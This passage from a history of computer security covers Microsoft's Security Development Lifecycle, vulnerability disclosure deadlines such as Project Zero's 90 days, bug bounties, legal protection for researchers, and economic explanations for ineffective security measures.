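Microsoft was already changing when Culp wrote. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, recalls in the company's history for the memo's twentieth anniversary that Code Red and Nimda had made some customers reconsider its web server. In October 2001 the team behind .NET, a set of tools for building programs, showed him security flaws it had found in its own work. The flaws were serious enough that the team stopped development, trained everyone in security and looked for more. In December Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman.

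Gates sent his memo on "Trustworthy Computing" to all employees in January 2002. If they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, he wrote, "we need to choose security". Lemos reports that over the following year the company halted much of its product development, trained nearly 8,500 developers and had them review Windows code for flaws, and that Microsoft estimated the cost at $100 million. Teams for its other products held their own "security pushes". The one for Exchange, its email server, included an eight-week code review that found insecure default settings and permissions as well as programming errors, according to Bekker (2002), in *Exchange 2000 SP3 Posted*.

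Slammer hit a year after the memo. Blaster followed in August 2003 and eventually infected more than 25 million PCs, by Microsoft's count. Microsoft then turned its next big update to Windows XP into a security release.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

A security push squeezes into a few weeks work that should happen throughout a project. Microsoft therefore turned the lessons into a permanent routine, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which it launched in July 2004, according to its *A Decade of SDL*. Steve Lipner, one of the people in charge, had earlier led the development of Digital's class A1 system and had seen how little demand there was for it. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the SDL's six phases.

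1. **Requirements.** A central security team assigns an adviser to the product. Together with the developers, the adviser settles what the product must achieve before it can ship.
2. **Design.** The developers write a threat model for each component. They list what it has to protect, every route by which someone could reach it, what could go wrong there and how likely that is, and then choose countermeasures. They also switch off features that few customers need, so that attackers have less to aim at.
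3. **Implementation.** Programmers avoid risky functions, such as the older commands for copying text that make buffer overflows easy. Scanning tools search the code for known kinds of mistake, and colleagues review it by eye. Testers also use "fuzzing", which means feeding a program corrupted input to see whether it fails.
4. **Verification.** Once the product is complete enough for outside trials, the whole team holds a security push and goes over the code again, including old code inherited from earlier versions.
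5. **Release.** Two to six months before the product is finished, the central team carries out a Final Security Review. It rechecks bugs that the developers had decided were harmless, tries newly reported attacks on similar software, and for major products attempts to break in, sometimes with outside contractors.
6. **Response.** When someone reports a flaw after release, staff work out why it got through and which test would have caught it. Microsoft planned to revise the SDL twice a year in the light of what they learned.

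Lipner and Howard treated the attempted break-in as a check on the earlier phases, not as the main way to find flaws. If the testers found many flaws, the earlier phases had failed, and the developers had to go back to them instead of just patching those flaws. Karger and Schell had reached a similar view of tiger teams thirty years before. Microsoft's security staff considered threat modelling the most valuable step, though Lipner and Howard acknowledged that this was opinion rather than measurement.

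The SDL also differed from the Orange Book and its international successor, the Common Criteria. According to Epstein (2004), in *Review of the 20th Annual Computer Security Applications Conference*, Lipner told a conference in December 2004 that the Common Criteria tested security features, which are not where attackers look. An evaluator might confirm that a login screen worked properly, while an intruder got in through a buffer overflow in a feature unrelated to security.

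### What the bulletin counts show

Microsoft judged the results by counting security bulletins, the notices it publishes when it patches a flaw. Lipner and Howard compared Windows 2000, which predated the new methods, with Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows to use most of them. They also compared SQL Server and Exchange before and after the updates the pushes produced. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) gives their figures for Windows. The other rows in the table come from counts Microsoft released in 2004.

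| Product | Period | Bulletins before | Bulletins after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 2005 count | First year on the market | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Windows, 2004 count | First 320 days on the market | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months either side of the update | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months either side of the update | 7 | 1 | 86% |

The Windows figures are unlikely to be due to chance. If bulletins were independent and equally likely before and after, a split at least as uneven as 62 to 24 would occur less than once in 10,000 times. A split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would occur about once in 14, so the Exchange result is weak evidence by itself. Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but said it was too early for conclusive claims. A few months later, Howard was less careful and answered "a resounding Yes!" to the question of whether the SDL works.

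The two Windows counts are inconsistent, however. If both were right, 22 of the 62 bulletins from Windows 2000's first year would have come in about the last 45 days of that year. Microsoft probably changed the period or the rules between the two counts. It had also rated the severity of the Windows 2000 bulletins itself, retroactively, because its current scale did not exist when it issued them. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) denied any "trickery". Bulletin counts are also a rough measure, since one bulletin can cover several flaws.

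The baseline also makes the SDL look more effective than it should. Microsoft issued a record 100 bulletins in 2000, which was most of Windows 2000's first year on the market, and only 60 in 2001, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). The total had already dropped by 40% before Gates wrote his memo. It was then 72 in 2002, 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004. The count is also a poor measure of harm, because it fell in 2001, the year of Code Red and Nimda.

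The timing makes it hard to say what caused SQL Server's improvement. The update came out in January 2003, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *SP3 Posted for SQL Server 2000* (2003), and Slammer struck the same month. Microsoft then had the entire SQL Server team search the code again. That second search, rather than the earlier push, may account for some of the fall from 13 bulletins to 3.

Lipner graded the SDL on flaws that outsiders reported because Microsoft could not control those reports and so could not fudge the count. That is a good reason, but the measure also depends on how hard outsiders were looking. If Culp's campaign had discouraged them, the count would have fallen even if the software had not improved. Microsoft does not seem to have driven them away. Howard told developers to follow Bugtraq for news of flaws, and he announced the SDL paper there in *Security Development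 Lifecycle Whitepaper Available* (2005).

Microsoft's software probably improved, but the counts can't show by how much, and they are even weaker evidence of why the company changed. Lipner (2010), in *The Security Development Lifecycle*, credited researchers in search of a reputation with getting Microsoft to set up a process for repairing reported flaws, and placed the worms immediately before the memo and the pushes. Customers were pressing the company too, and by late 2001 Gartner's analysts were advising companies to abandon Microsoft's web server. But the customers were angry largely because of the worms, which used flaws that researchers had published. If Culp was right that publication helped the worms' authors, then some of the pressure that full disclosure put on Microsoft came from the damage he blamed on disclosure.

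## Deadlines, bounties and legal protection for outside testers, 2000–2026

Two timetables for publishing flaws already existed when Culp complained of anarchy in 2001. In *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, posted to Bugtraq in June 2000, the hacker rain forest puppy (2000) wrote that makers kept protesting that nobody had given them a chance to respond, or appealed to an "unwritten" standard of advance notice. The October revision, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), gives a maker five working days to answer a researcher's email. After that, the maker has to report its progress at least every five working days, and if it goes quiet the researcher may publish. The policy does not require a patch within five days, although some makers objected that they could not write one that fast. A maker that stays in touch can have as long as it reasonably needs, which could delay publication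 for a very long time.

The CERT Coordination Center chose a fixed deadline instead. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced that from 9 October CERT would publish every flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a patch existed. CERT could move the date if attackers were already using the flaw, if the threat was unusually serious or trivial, or if the fix required changing a technical standard. It still would not publish exploit code. According to Lemos (2000), in *CERT to disclose software flaws*, Hernan said the industry was moving away from "polar extremes". But the extremes remained. That same week a Bulgarian researcher, Georgi Guninski, published a flaw in Internet Explorer after giving Microsoft 24 hours, and Marcus Ranum, the founder of a security company, had recently called people who released attack tools "weapons dealers". CERT/CC's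 current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day rule.

Formal standards took much longer. In 2002 Wysopal and Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, proposed a disclosure process to the body that sets internet standards, but the draft expired without becoming a standard. *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), a history published by disclose.io, a project that writes model disclosure terms, gives the dates. In November 2013 the International Organization for Standardization and the IEC, another standards body, published ISO/IEC 30111, which covers how a maker handles reports internally. Three months later they published ISO/IEC 29147, which covers a maker's dealings with outsiders, including how it receives reports and tells customers about flaws. Researchers also had trouble finding where to send reports, and RFPolicy had advised those who could find no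 contact to guess five addresses, such as "secure@" and "support@" the maker's domain. Internet engineers did not publish a common format for stating where reports should go, called security.txt, until 2022.

### Project Zero's 90 days

For over a decade, Google's researchers let software makers decide when to publish flaws. Many patches took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, reported a flaw in Windows XP to Microsoft and published it five days later with a working exploit. He said he was acting on his own behalf and that Microsoft would have ignored a report without an exploit. Microsoft replied that attackers could easily get around the workaround he had proposed, and that this proved it needed more time (Prince, 2010, *Responsible Disclosure Remains in Murky Waters*).

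In July 2014 Google announced Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software from any maker. It gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already exploiting it, and then publishes the technical details. In February 2015 it added a 14-day extension for makers who commit to releasing a patch within that time. By July 2025 it had made ten exceptions. The longest, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors.

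The table uses the team's own totals up to July 2025. Its first row comes from subtracting the later period from the whole.

| Period | Flaws | Patched by day 90 | Patched during the extension | Published without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13 February 2015 | 204 | 169 (83%) | No extension available | 35 (17%) |
| Since then | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 (12%) | 60 (3%) |

Project Zero puts its lifetime success rate at 95.5%. But the share of flaws patched within 90 days has hardly changed, and the drop in missed deadlines comes almost entirely from extending the deadline. The extension may still be worthwhile, because some software makers release patches on a fixed day each month and had been missing the deadline by a day or two.

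Makers may also have become faster at patching within the 90 days. Schoen (2022) reported that the average time to a patch fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those from 2021. Most of that fall came from a mixed group of smaller makers and projects, which changed from year to year. If the 2021 mix of reports is applied to both years, the average for the four makers listed separately (Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux) falls from about 64 days to 59. Schoen also warned that makers may handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's because they know the team will publish.

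### One report, step by step

Imagination is a British company that designs PowerVR graphics processors for other firms' chips. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public log, lists a flaw in PowerVR that took this course in 2026 under the team's rules:

1. **27 February, day 0.** Project Zero sent Imagination a technical description of the flaw and notice of the 90-day deadline.
2. **Early March.** Within about a week, the team named the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline in its public log. It gave no details of the flaw.
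3. **22 May, day 84.** Imagination fixed two other PowerVR flaws that Project Zero had reported on the same day, but not this one.
4. **28 May, day 90.** The deadline passed. Unless a maker has promised a patch within 14 days, this is when the details become public.
5. **8 June, day 101.** Imagination fixed the flaw, three days before an extension would have run out.
6. **27 June, day 120.** This was the last date for publishing the details. A maker that meets the deadline gets 30 days after its patch for customers to install it. Because Imagination was late, they had 19.
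7. **3 November.** The log still gave the first user device known to have the fix as "Unknown".

Project Zero introduced the early notice in July 2025 to address the delay between a supplier's fix and its delivery to users. Imagination's fix, for example, protects nobody until the companies that use its designs pass it on to their customers. Willis (2025) argued that this delay had greatly lengthened the life of many flaws. A phone maker that sees the notice can ask its supplier about the patch. Willis said the notice contains nothing that would materially help an attacker find the flaw, though he conceded that it may bring unwelcome attention to makers with no downstream companies to warn. So far the log gives outsiders little information about when fixes reach users. It names a first protected device for only 11 of the 57 flaws resolved in its 2026 list.

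### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

Project Zero has no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline, so its record can't show that the deadline made software makers patch faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) had attempted such a comparison in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Some of the flaws had become public before the software's maker had a patch, and others had not.

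They used a survival model, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Here a flaw "survives" until the software's maker releases a patch. The model estimates the hazard, which is roughly the chance of a patch on a given day if there has been none so far. It can include flaws that still had no patch when the study ended, because they are known to have survived at least until then. Leaving them out would make the slowest makers look faster than they were.

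Disclosure raised the chance of a patch by 137%, to 2.37 times its level without disclosure. As an invented example, if makers patched 2% of the remaining secret flaws each day, half would be patched after about 34 days, compared with about 14 days at 2.37 times that rate. The researchers estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source companies. Publicity was not the only influence on makers, who were slower when CERT was not handling the flaw, perhaps because CERT had better contacts and supplied useful analysis.

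The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), gives the effect as "nearly two and a half times", which is the same estimate rounded. It adds a check against a second public data set, which gave consistent results.

However, the flaws made public were not a random sample, and the answer may depend on how the analyst adjusts for that. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed 2,242 records from 2001 to 2003 that the researchers had shared. In the raw figures, makers took longer to patch public flaws than secret ones. The blog suggested that people reported the most dangerous flaws privately and makers dealt with those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer,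 which would support Arora and colleagues.

That conclusion looks like a misreading. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means the patch comes sooner, and the blog's coefficients for private reports are positive on average. Unless the blog labelled the variable backwards, its model agrees with its raw figures and contradicts the original study. The blog describes its own averaging as "hand waving" and the model's fit as very poor, so its results do not refute the study, but they are a reason to treat the 137% as one estimate from one period.

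### Whether disclosure does more harm than good

Faster patches help customers only if they lead to fewer break-ins. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla doubted that they do, even when the patch and the announcement come out together. Announcing a flaw tells every attacker about it, and customers are slow to install patches, as Culp had complained. If the researcher had kept quiet, perhaps nobody else would ever have found the flaw.

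Let *p* be the probability that an attacker independently finds the flaw. Let *C*<sub>pub</sub> be the damage attackers do after the announcement, and *C*<sub>priv</sub> the damage they do beforehand if they find the flaw first. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

*p* has to exceed 80% if secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, and 50% if they do equal damage. Rescorla reasoned that *p* can be no higher than the share of a program's flaws that anyone ever finds. His data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. In that case the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, *p* is tiny, and removing one flaw makes little difference.

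Rescorla mostly chose assumptions that favoured disclosure, such as that anyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker. But he also assumed that people find flaws in random order. If researchers and attackers look in the same places with similar tools, *p* could be far higher. Project Zero believes that attackers find the flaws it reports often enough to justify a deadline, though it can't say how often. Rescorla also left out the pressure that publicity puts on makers, because he knew of no good data on it. Arora and colleagues then tried to measure that effect.

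Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested the idea of an unlimited supply of flaws on OpenBSD, a free operating system. They followed fifteen versions over seven and a half years and found that 62% of the reported flaws had been there since the first. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of those old flaws became less frequent over time, but the decline was slow, and half of the old flaws lasted at least 2.6 years into the study. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable, as one would expect if finding and fixing old flaws works, even though today's developers did not necessarily write safer code.

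These results count against Rescorla's most pessimistic possibility, but they cover only two projects, and OpenBSD's developers put unusual effort into checking their code. As with Microsoft's bulletin counts, a fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking for flaws. A limited supply of flaws also does not guarantee a high *p*, so his inequality could still weigh against disclosing a particular flaw.

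The most direct evidence of harm concerns exploit code. Kenna Security, which sold tools for deciding what to patch first, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied 473 flaws that attackers were known to have used. For about a third of them, somebody published an exploit before the patch, and attackers got an average head start of 47 days, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. Companies also took longer to deal with these flaws once the patch arrived, so early exploits do not seem to have made them act faster. The researchers cautioned that published exploit code helps antivirus companies recognise attacks, so it may increase the number they detect rather than the number that take place. Since attackers had used every flaw in the sample, the study can't show how often published flaws go unused.

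This is evidence against publishing exploits without warning. It is weaker evidence about deadlines, since only 3% of the flaws found by Project Zero have become public without a patch since 2015. The team argues that even those do little short-term harm, because it usually publishes only one of several flaws an attacker would need to combine, and the patch usually follows soon after. In its log for November 2026, however, six flaws were past their deadlines without a patch, five of them in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. Two of the Pixel flaws had been waiting since 17 March.

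### Bug bounties

A deadline pushes the maker to fix a bug quickly but doesn't pay the researcher. RFPolicy suggested thanking researchers with public credit and perhaps a free software licence, but strongly discouraged money because it might look like extortion. Netscape had already offered money in October 1995 to people who found bugs in a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. Such a standing offer is called a bug bounty. Few companies copied Netscape until Google and Facebook publicised their own programmes in the early 2010s. Bugcrowd and HackerOne, both founded in 2012, turned bounties into a service that any company could buy. In 2016 the US Department of Defense launched a bounty programme called "Hack the Pentagon".

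*The platformization of cybersecurity* (Plantin and Hurel, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 people who had run bounty programmes at ten companies. The company decides which systems people may test, what kinds of flaw it will pay for and how much. The bounty platform finds researchers, checks their identities, handles payment and, for an extra fee, filters the reports. The company's programme manager then has to find out who there is responsible for the faulty system and persuade them to fix it. Managers had no trouble getting reports, but many were duplicates or raw output from automatic scanners, and AI-written reports have since made this problem worse. A few researchers earn a lot, but most earn little or nothing.

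A company can open its bounty programme to everyone or keep it private and invite only selected researchers. Private programmes usually pay better, but they often forbid researchers to discuss their findings without the company's permission. Critics such as Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's bounties, object that a company can use such terms to buy silence. It can pay for a report and never fix the flaw, much as software makers could leave reported flaws unfixed in CERT's early years. A researcher who publishes anyway risks losing the reward and future invitations.

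In late 2016 two men demanded money from Uber after copying the data of 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme and had them sign confidentiality agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. The company's new management revealed the breach a year later. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

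Uber was covering up a theft, which is very different from running an ordinary private bounty. The managers in Plantin and Hurel's study described negotiating with researchers over when to publish, and some cautious companies might not invite any testers if they could not insist on secrecy. Private testing can make software safer, but customers who never learn what the testers found, or whether anyone fixed it, have little more reason to trust the company than they would without a bounty.

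### Threats and injunctions, 2001–2008

Researchers who refused such terms, or never received an offer, could face a lawsuit. In September 2000 a music-industry group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, challenged the public to remove its hidden copyright marks from recordings. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleagues succeeded, but gave up their chance of the prize because claiming it meant promising confidentiality. When they prepared to present a paper on their results in April 2001, the industry warned them by letter that they might be sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law against breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The researchers withdrew the paper, went to court for the right to publish it, and presented it that August after the industry said it had never intended to sue.

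Michael Lynn found that an attacker could take control of Cisco's routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. Cisco had already patched the flaw he used. In July 2005 Cisco and Lynn's employer, Internet Security Systems, cancelled his talk at the Black Hat conference, and workers tore his slides out of the printed programme. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. The two companies sued him the same day, and he settled by agreeing never to discuss the material again.

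In the summer of 2008, three MIT students planned to explain weaknesses in Boston's fare card system at the DEF CON hacker conference. The transit authority obtained a court order that stopped them the day before the talk, but the organisers had already handed out the slides. The authority had also attached the students' confidential report to its court papers, which anyone could read. Ten days later, another judge refused to extend the order.

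In the Netherlands, researchers at Radboud University had worked out the secret cipher in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in fare cards in Boston, London and many other cities. They told its maker, NXP, in March and planned to publish in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop them. The court refused on grounds of free expression, and held that any damage would come from NXP selling a flawed chip, not from an article about it. NXP had relied on keeping the cipher's design secret, a practice Kerckhoffs had warned against in 1883.

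None of these efforts kept the central finding secret for long. Other legal threats may have succeeded unnoticed, because a researcher who gives in quietly leaves no court record. Ferguson's decision to withhold the details of Intel's flaw in 2001 is known only because he announced it.

### Legal protection since 2014

Companies could remove some of the legal risk themselves. In 2014 Bugcrowd published a model policy with a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules. Dropbox went further in March 2018. It declared such research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, under which liability depends on whether the owner has authorised access. It also promised not to sue under the DMCA. Disclose.io combined these and other texts into standard terms that any company could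 copy. However, a company's promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems the researcher touches.

The US government dealt with the two laws separately. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant temporary exceptions to the DMCA, approved one for good-faith security research. It took effect a year later, and the Librarian has renewed it every three years since 2018, with fewer restrictions than the original. The exception lets researchers break a digital lock to test a device, but it does not protect them if they distribute a tool for breaking the lock. This is a problem for researchers who believe, as the L0pht did, that only a working exploit convinces a maker.

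In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the hacking law for security research done in good faith. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money to keep it quiet does not qualify. The department can change this policy, and companies can still sue researchers. Belgium put protection into law in 2023, on strict conditions. Researchers must do no more than the test requires, notify the affected organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, and get the centre's permission before they publish.

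The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties on the maker instead. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in a product it sells in the EU has had 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. Makers do not have to report a flaw that only a researcher has found. From 11 December 2027, makers must also have a policy for coordinated disclosure. The act gives outsiders no general right to test the products.

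## Why untested measures survive: the economic and logical explanations, 2001–2016

When outsiders have no right to test a product, its security depends on how much somebody inside the company cares. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, used evidence from cash machines to argue that how much a company cares depends largely on who pays when the product fails.

### Who pays for cash-machine fraud

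By the early 1990s, bank customers in several countries were complaining of "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine debits for money they had never taken out. In the United States, Dorothy Judd had sued Citibank over hers. The judge ruled that the bank could not simply claim its systems were infallible, because no customer could prove otherwise. Federal rules then made banks refund every disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was cheating. But British banks could tell customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

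In 1992 hundreds of British customers sued, and their side hired Anderson as an expert. For *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson 1993), he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements and searched the literature. He found that thieves mostly exploited blunders and hardly ever broke a cipher. One bank clerk issued an extra card for the account of a woman in Hastings and used it to make 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe her when she complained, and it identified the thief only because he confessed. At another institution, a programming error gave every customer the same PIN. The error went unnoticed for a long time because strict rules for handling PIN letters kept employees from seeing any PIN but their own.

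The banks used the location of disputed withdrawals as evidence against the customers who complained. They argued that a computer fault would scatter these withdrawals across the country, whereas most happened near the customer's home or workplace, so the customer must have been careless. But a thief on the staff of the local branch would produce the same pattern. In June 1992 a Treasury minister said errors affected at most two in three million transactions. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the official figure rose in steps to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times as high. Anderson guessed that the rate was 1 in 10,000.

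In *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), Anderson compared the security that British and American banks bought. British banks used hardware security modules, tamper-resistant computers that process PINs so that the bank's own programmers never see them. Most American banks, though liable for fraud, encrypted PINs in ordinary software. They lost only about $15,000 a year each to customers' false claims, and in risky areas such as New York they used cameras to settle disputes. Anderson concluded that the British modules were really for "due diligence rather than security". The modules gave bankers something to cite when they fought a customer's claim.

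By 2001, Anderson was describing this as a general pattern in *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001). American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud. According to Anderson's *Security Economics* (2012), the economist Hal Varian had suggested to him over dinner in 2000 that the reason was moral hazard, which means that people take less care when somebody else bears the cost. British bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so some became careless and others stole.

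This survey of failures was written by an expert for one side, and it does not compare similar banks under different rules. Countries also differed in ways other than their rules. Italy had the worst card forgery, with losses of almost 0.5% of cash-machine turnover, partly because its machines were mostly offline and a gang could use many copies of one card at the same time. The danger the modules were meant to address was also real. At one bank that had set up its encryption software badly, technicians worked out the PINs of stolen cards for local criminals.

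There is stronger evidence that the banks' claims of infallibility were false. In Norway, a thief with a stolen card took 18,000 kroner when the system's limits should have stopped him at 11,000. The bank refunded the extra 7,000 without explanation and still blamed the customer for the rest. In England, prosecutors charged Norma Hendy with stealing from a colleague by cash machine, and the bank insisted that nobody could have made the withdrawal without the colleague's card and PIN. When the defence demanded the bank's security manuals and audit reports, the bank refused to produce them, and the court acquitted her. Scrutiny by an opposing expert in court was the closest these systems came to outside testing.

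The harm from an insecure computer can also fall on someone other than its owner. Varian pointed out that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computers, but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals from using those computers to attack Amazon.

### The market for lemons

Liability helps explain why some owners do not want good protection. Others want it but may not get it, because they cannot recognise it.

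George Akerlof, an American economist, explained in 1970 how a market can be ruined when buyers can't judge quality. Anderson and Moore give a simple version in *Information Security Economics* (2007). A town has 100 used cars for sale, 50 good ones worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers don't. The average car is worth $1,500, so buyers will pay no more than that. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which leaves only lemons, and the price falls to about $1,000.

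The collapse can also happen in stages. Suppose the owners of good cars have different minimum prices, spread evenly between $1,200 and $2,000. Each time some of them leave the market, the average car gets worse and buyers lower their offers.

| Buyers offer | Good cars still for sale | Lemons for sale | Average value of a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 19 | 50 | $1,275 |
| $1,275 | 5 | 50 | $1,090 |
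| $1,090 | 0 | 50 | $1,000 |

In the end, a buyer who would pay $1,900 for a good car cannot find one, even though many owners would accept that price. This result depends on how much the owners want for their cars. If they would all take $1,400, every car in town could sell at $1,500.

The same reasoning applies to antivirus programs. If a good one costs $20 and a poor one costs $10, buyers who can't tell them apart may as well pay $10. The maker of the good program then can't recover the cost of its extra work, so it can either leave the market or do less work. A used car is already good or bad when its owner offers it for sale, but a software company can choose to make a worse program next year.

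Guarantees, brand names and certificates are the usual remedies, but they work only if a good product can earn them more easily than a bad one. Anderson thought the Orange Book had one advantage despite its faults, because the government evaluated products it would itself rely on. Under the European scheme that followed, and then under the Common Criteria, the maker chose and paid a commercial laboratory, which encouraged makers to look for the one that asked the fewest questions. A laboratory could in theory lose its licence, but Anderson and Moore write in *The Economics of Information Security* that national agencies were very reluctant to revoke one, even after a scandal, because they feared for the whole scheme's reputation. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory.

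A certificate can even be a reason to trust a website less. Benjamin Edelman studied seals of approval for websites and found that about 3% of all sites were malicious, compared with 8% of those certified by one large company. Dishonest businesses have the most to gain from looking trustworthy, so they are more likely to buy a seal that is easy to get.

### Silver bullets

In Akerlof's model, the seller knows which cars are good. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, objected that sellers of security often know no more than their customers. He sorted markets by who has the information, and defined a silver bullet as a product presented as effective without any rational way to back up the claim.

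| | Buyer knows the quality | Buyer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Ordinary goods | Lemons, such as used cars |
| **Seller does not** | Insurance, where customers know their own risks best | Silver bullets, such as security |

Grigg's example was a burglar alarm. Its owner can check that it beeps but not that it reduces burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it would help only a little, because the next burglar may have different skills and will be looking for whatever gap the first one missed.

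A thought experiment in Anderson's 2001 paper supports Grigg. Suppose a large program has a million bugs and each takes a billion hours of testing, on average, to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so they have a 1% chance of including the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times what his assumptions imply.) Even a maker with the source code and a huge budget would therefore not know how secure its program was. Anderson and Moore later conceded that in some cases "even the vendor does not know".

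Other sellers know their product is weak, or find out. Anderson once helped evaluate an alarm system that guarded bank vaults in more than a dozen countries. Its maker had claimed for years that the signals were encrypted, but they were only disguised, and even an amateur could have broken the disguise. When the maker learned of the result, it tried to intimidate Anderson's client into suppressing the report.

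If neither buyers nor sellers know what works, buyers have to choose on other grounds. Grigg thought that they mainly try to avoid blame. After a break-in, bad publicity can cost a company more than the theft itself, and competitors can make it worse by pointing to a measure the company lacked. If three companies each use a different measure and one suffers a break-in, the other two can say that it should have had theirs. Each can protect itself by adopting all three measures, and Grigg called the resulting list "best practices". From then on, no company gains by dropping a measure, even if experts criticise it. A better measure is also hard to introduce, because once one company adopts it, the others must either pay for it too or ridicule it.

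If security is a market for lemons, sellers' private opinions of their products should match how often customers suffer break-ins, and making sellers reveal what they know should help. If Grigg is right, sellers' claims should bear little relation to break-ins, companies with very different risks should buy the same list of products, and criticised products should stay on that list. Grigg proposed asking security companies what they would most like to get from their competitors. If they wanted data on threats, that would count against his explanation, while wanting customer lists would support it.

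Nobody seems to have run that survey. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on Grigg's blog Financial Cryptography, discusses a survey that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned from the research firm Forrester. Nearly every company rated its measures as equally effective, although the number and cost of their security incidents varied widely. The survey also found that compliance with rules drove security budgets more than security did. In one respect, this fits Grigg's account better than Akerlof's, because somebody who buys a lemon soon finds out, whereas these companies had not learned from their own incidents. But the survey covered only buyers, so, as Grigg admitted, it could not show whether the sellers were just as ignorant.

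### Why evidence adds measures but doesn't remove them

Grigg explained why a company gains nothing by dropping a useless measure. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that the company also could never prove the measure unnecessary.

1. Observation can show that something is insecure. If a thief guesses a password, that password was not secure.
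2. Observation can't show that something is secure, because security includes the future. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but somebody could still guess it tomorrow.
3. The claim that a password needs at least eight characters to be secure means that no shorter password is secure. To refute it, a critic would have to produce a short password that is secure.
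4. Since nobody can ever show that a password is secure, nobody can produce that counterexample. The claim is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could prove it wrong.
5. A new attack can therefore justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify taking one away. The list of measures only grows.

Let *Y* be the set of passwords that nobody will ever guess, and *X* the set that obeys some rule. Claiming that the rule is sufficient means claiming that *X* lies inside *Y*, and a single guessed password from *X* refutes that. Claiming that the rule is necessary means claiming that *Y* lies inside *X*. Refuting that requires a password in *Y* but outside *X*, and nobody can ever identify a member of *Y*.

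Mathematical proof does not solve the problem. A proof that a measure is necessary must assume that attackers can do something, such as steal a file of scrambled passwords, and no observation can show that they never will. By contrast, a single successful attack can disprove the assumption behind a proof that a measure is sufficient, which is that attackers cannot do something.

A more modest claim is that a measure improves security. Evidence that people who use the measure suffer less harm than people who don't would support this claim. But if both groups do equally well, the measure's defenders still have three replies. The measure may be a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference until a ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. Or the harm may be so rare that the study was too small to detect a difference. Each reply is sometimes correct, but someone who can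 always fall back on one of them never has to give up the measure.

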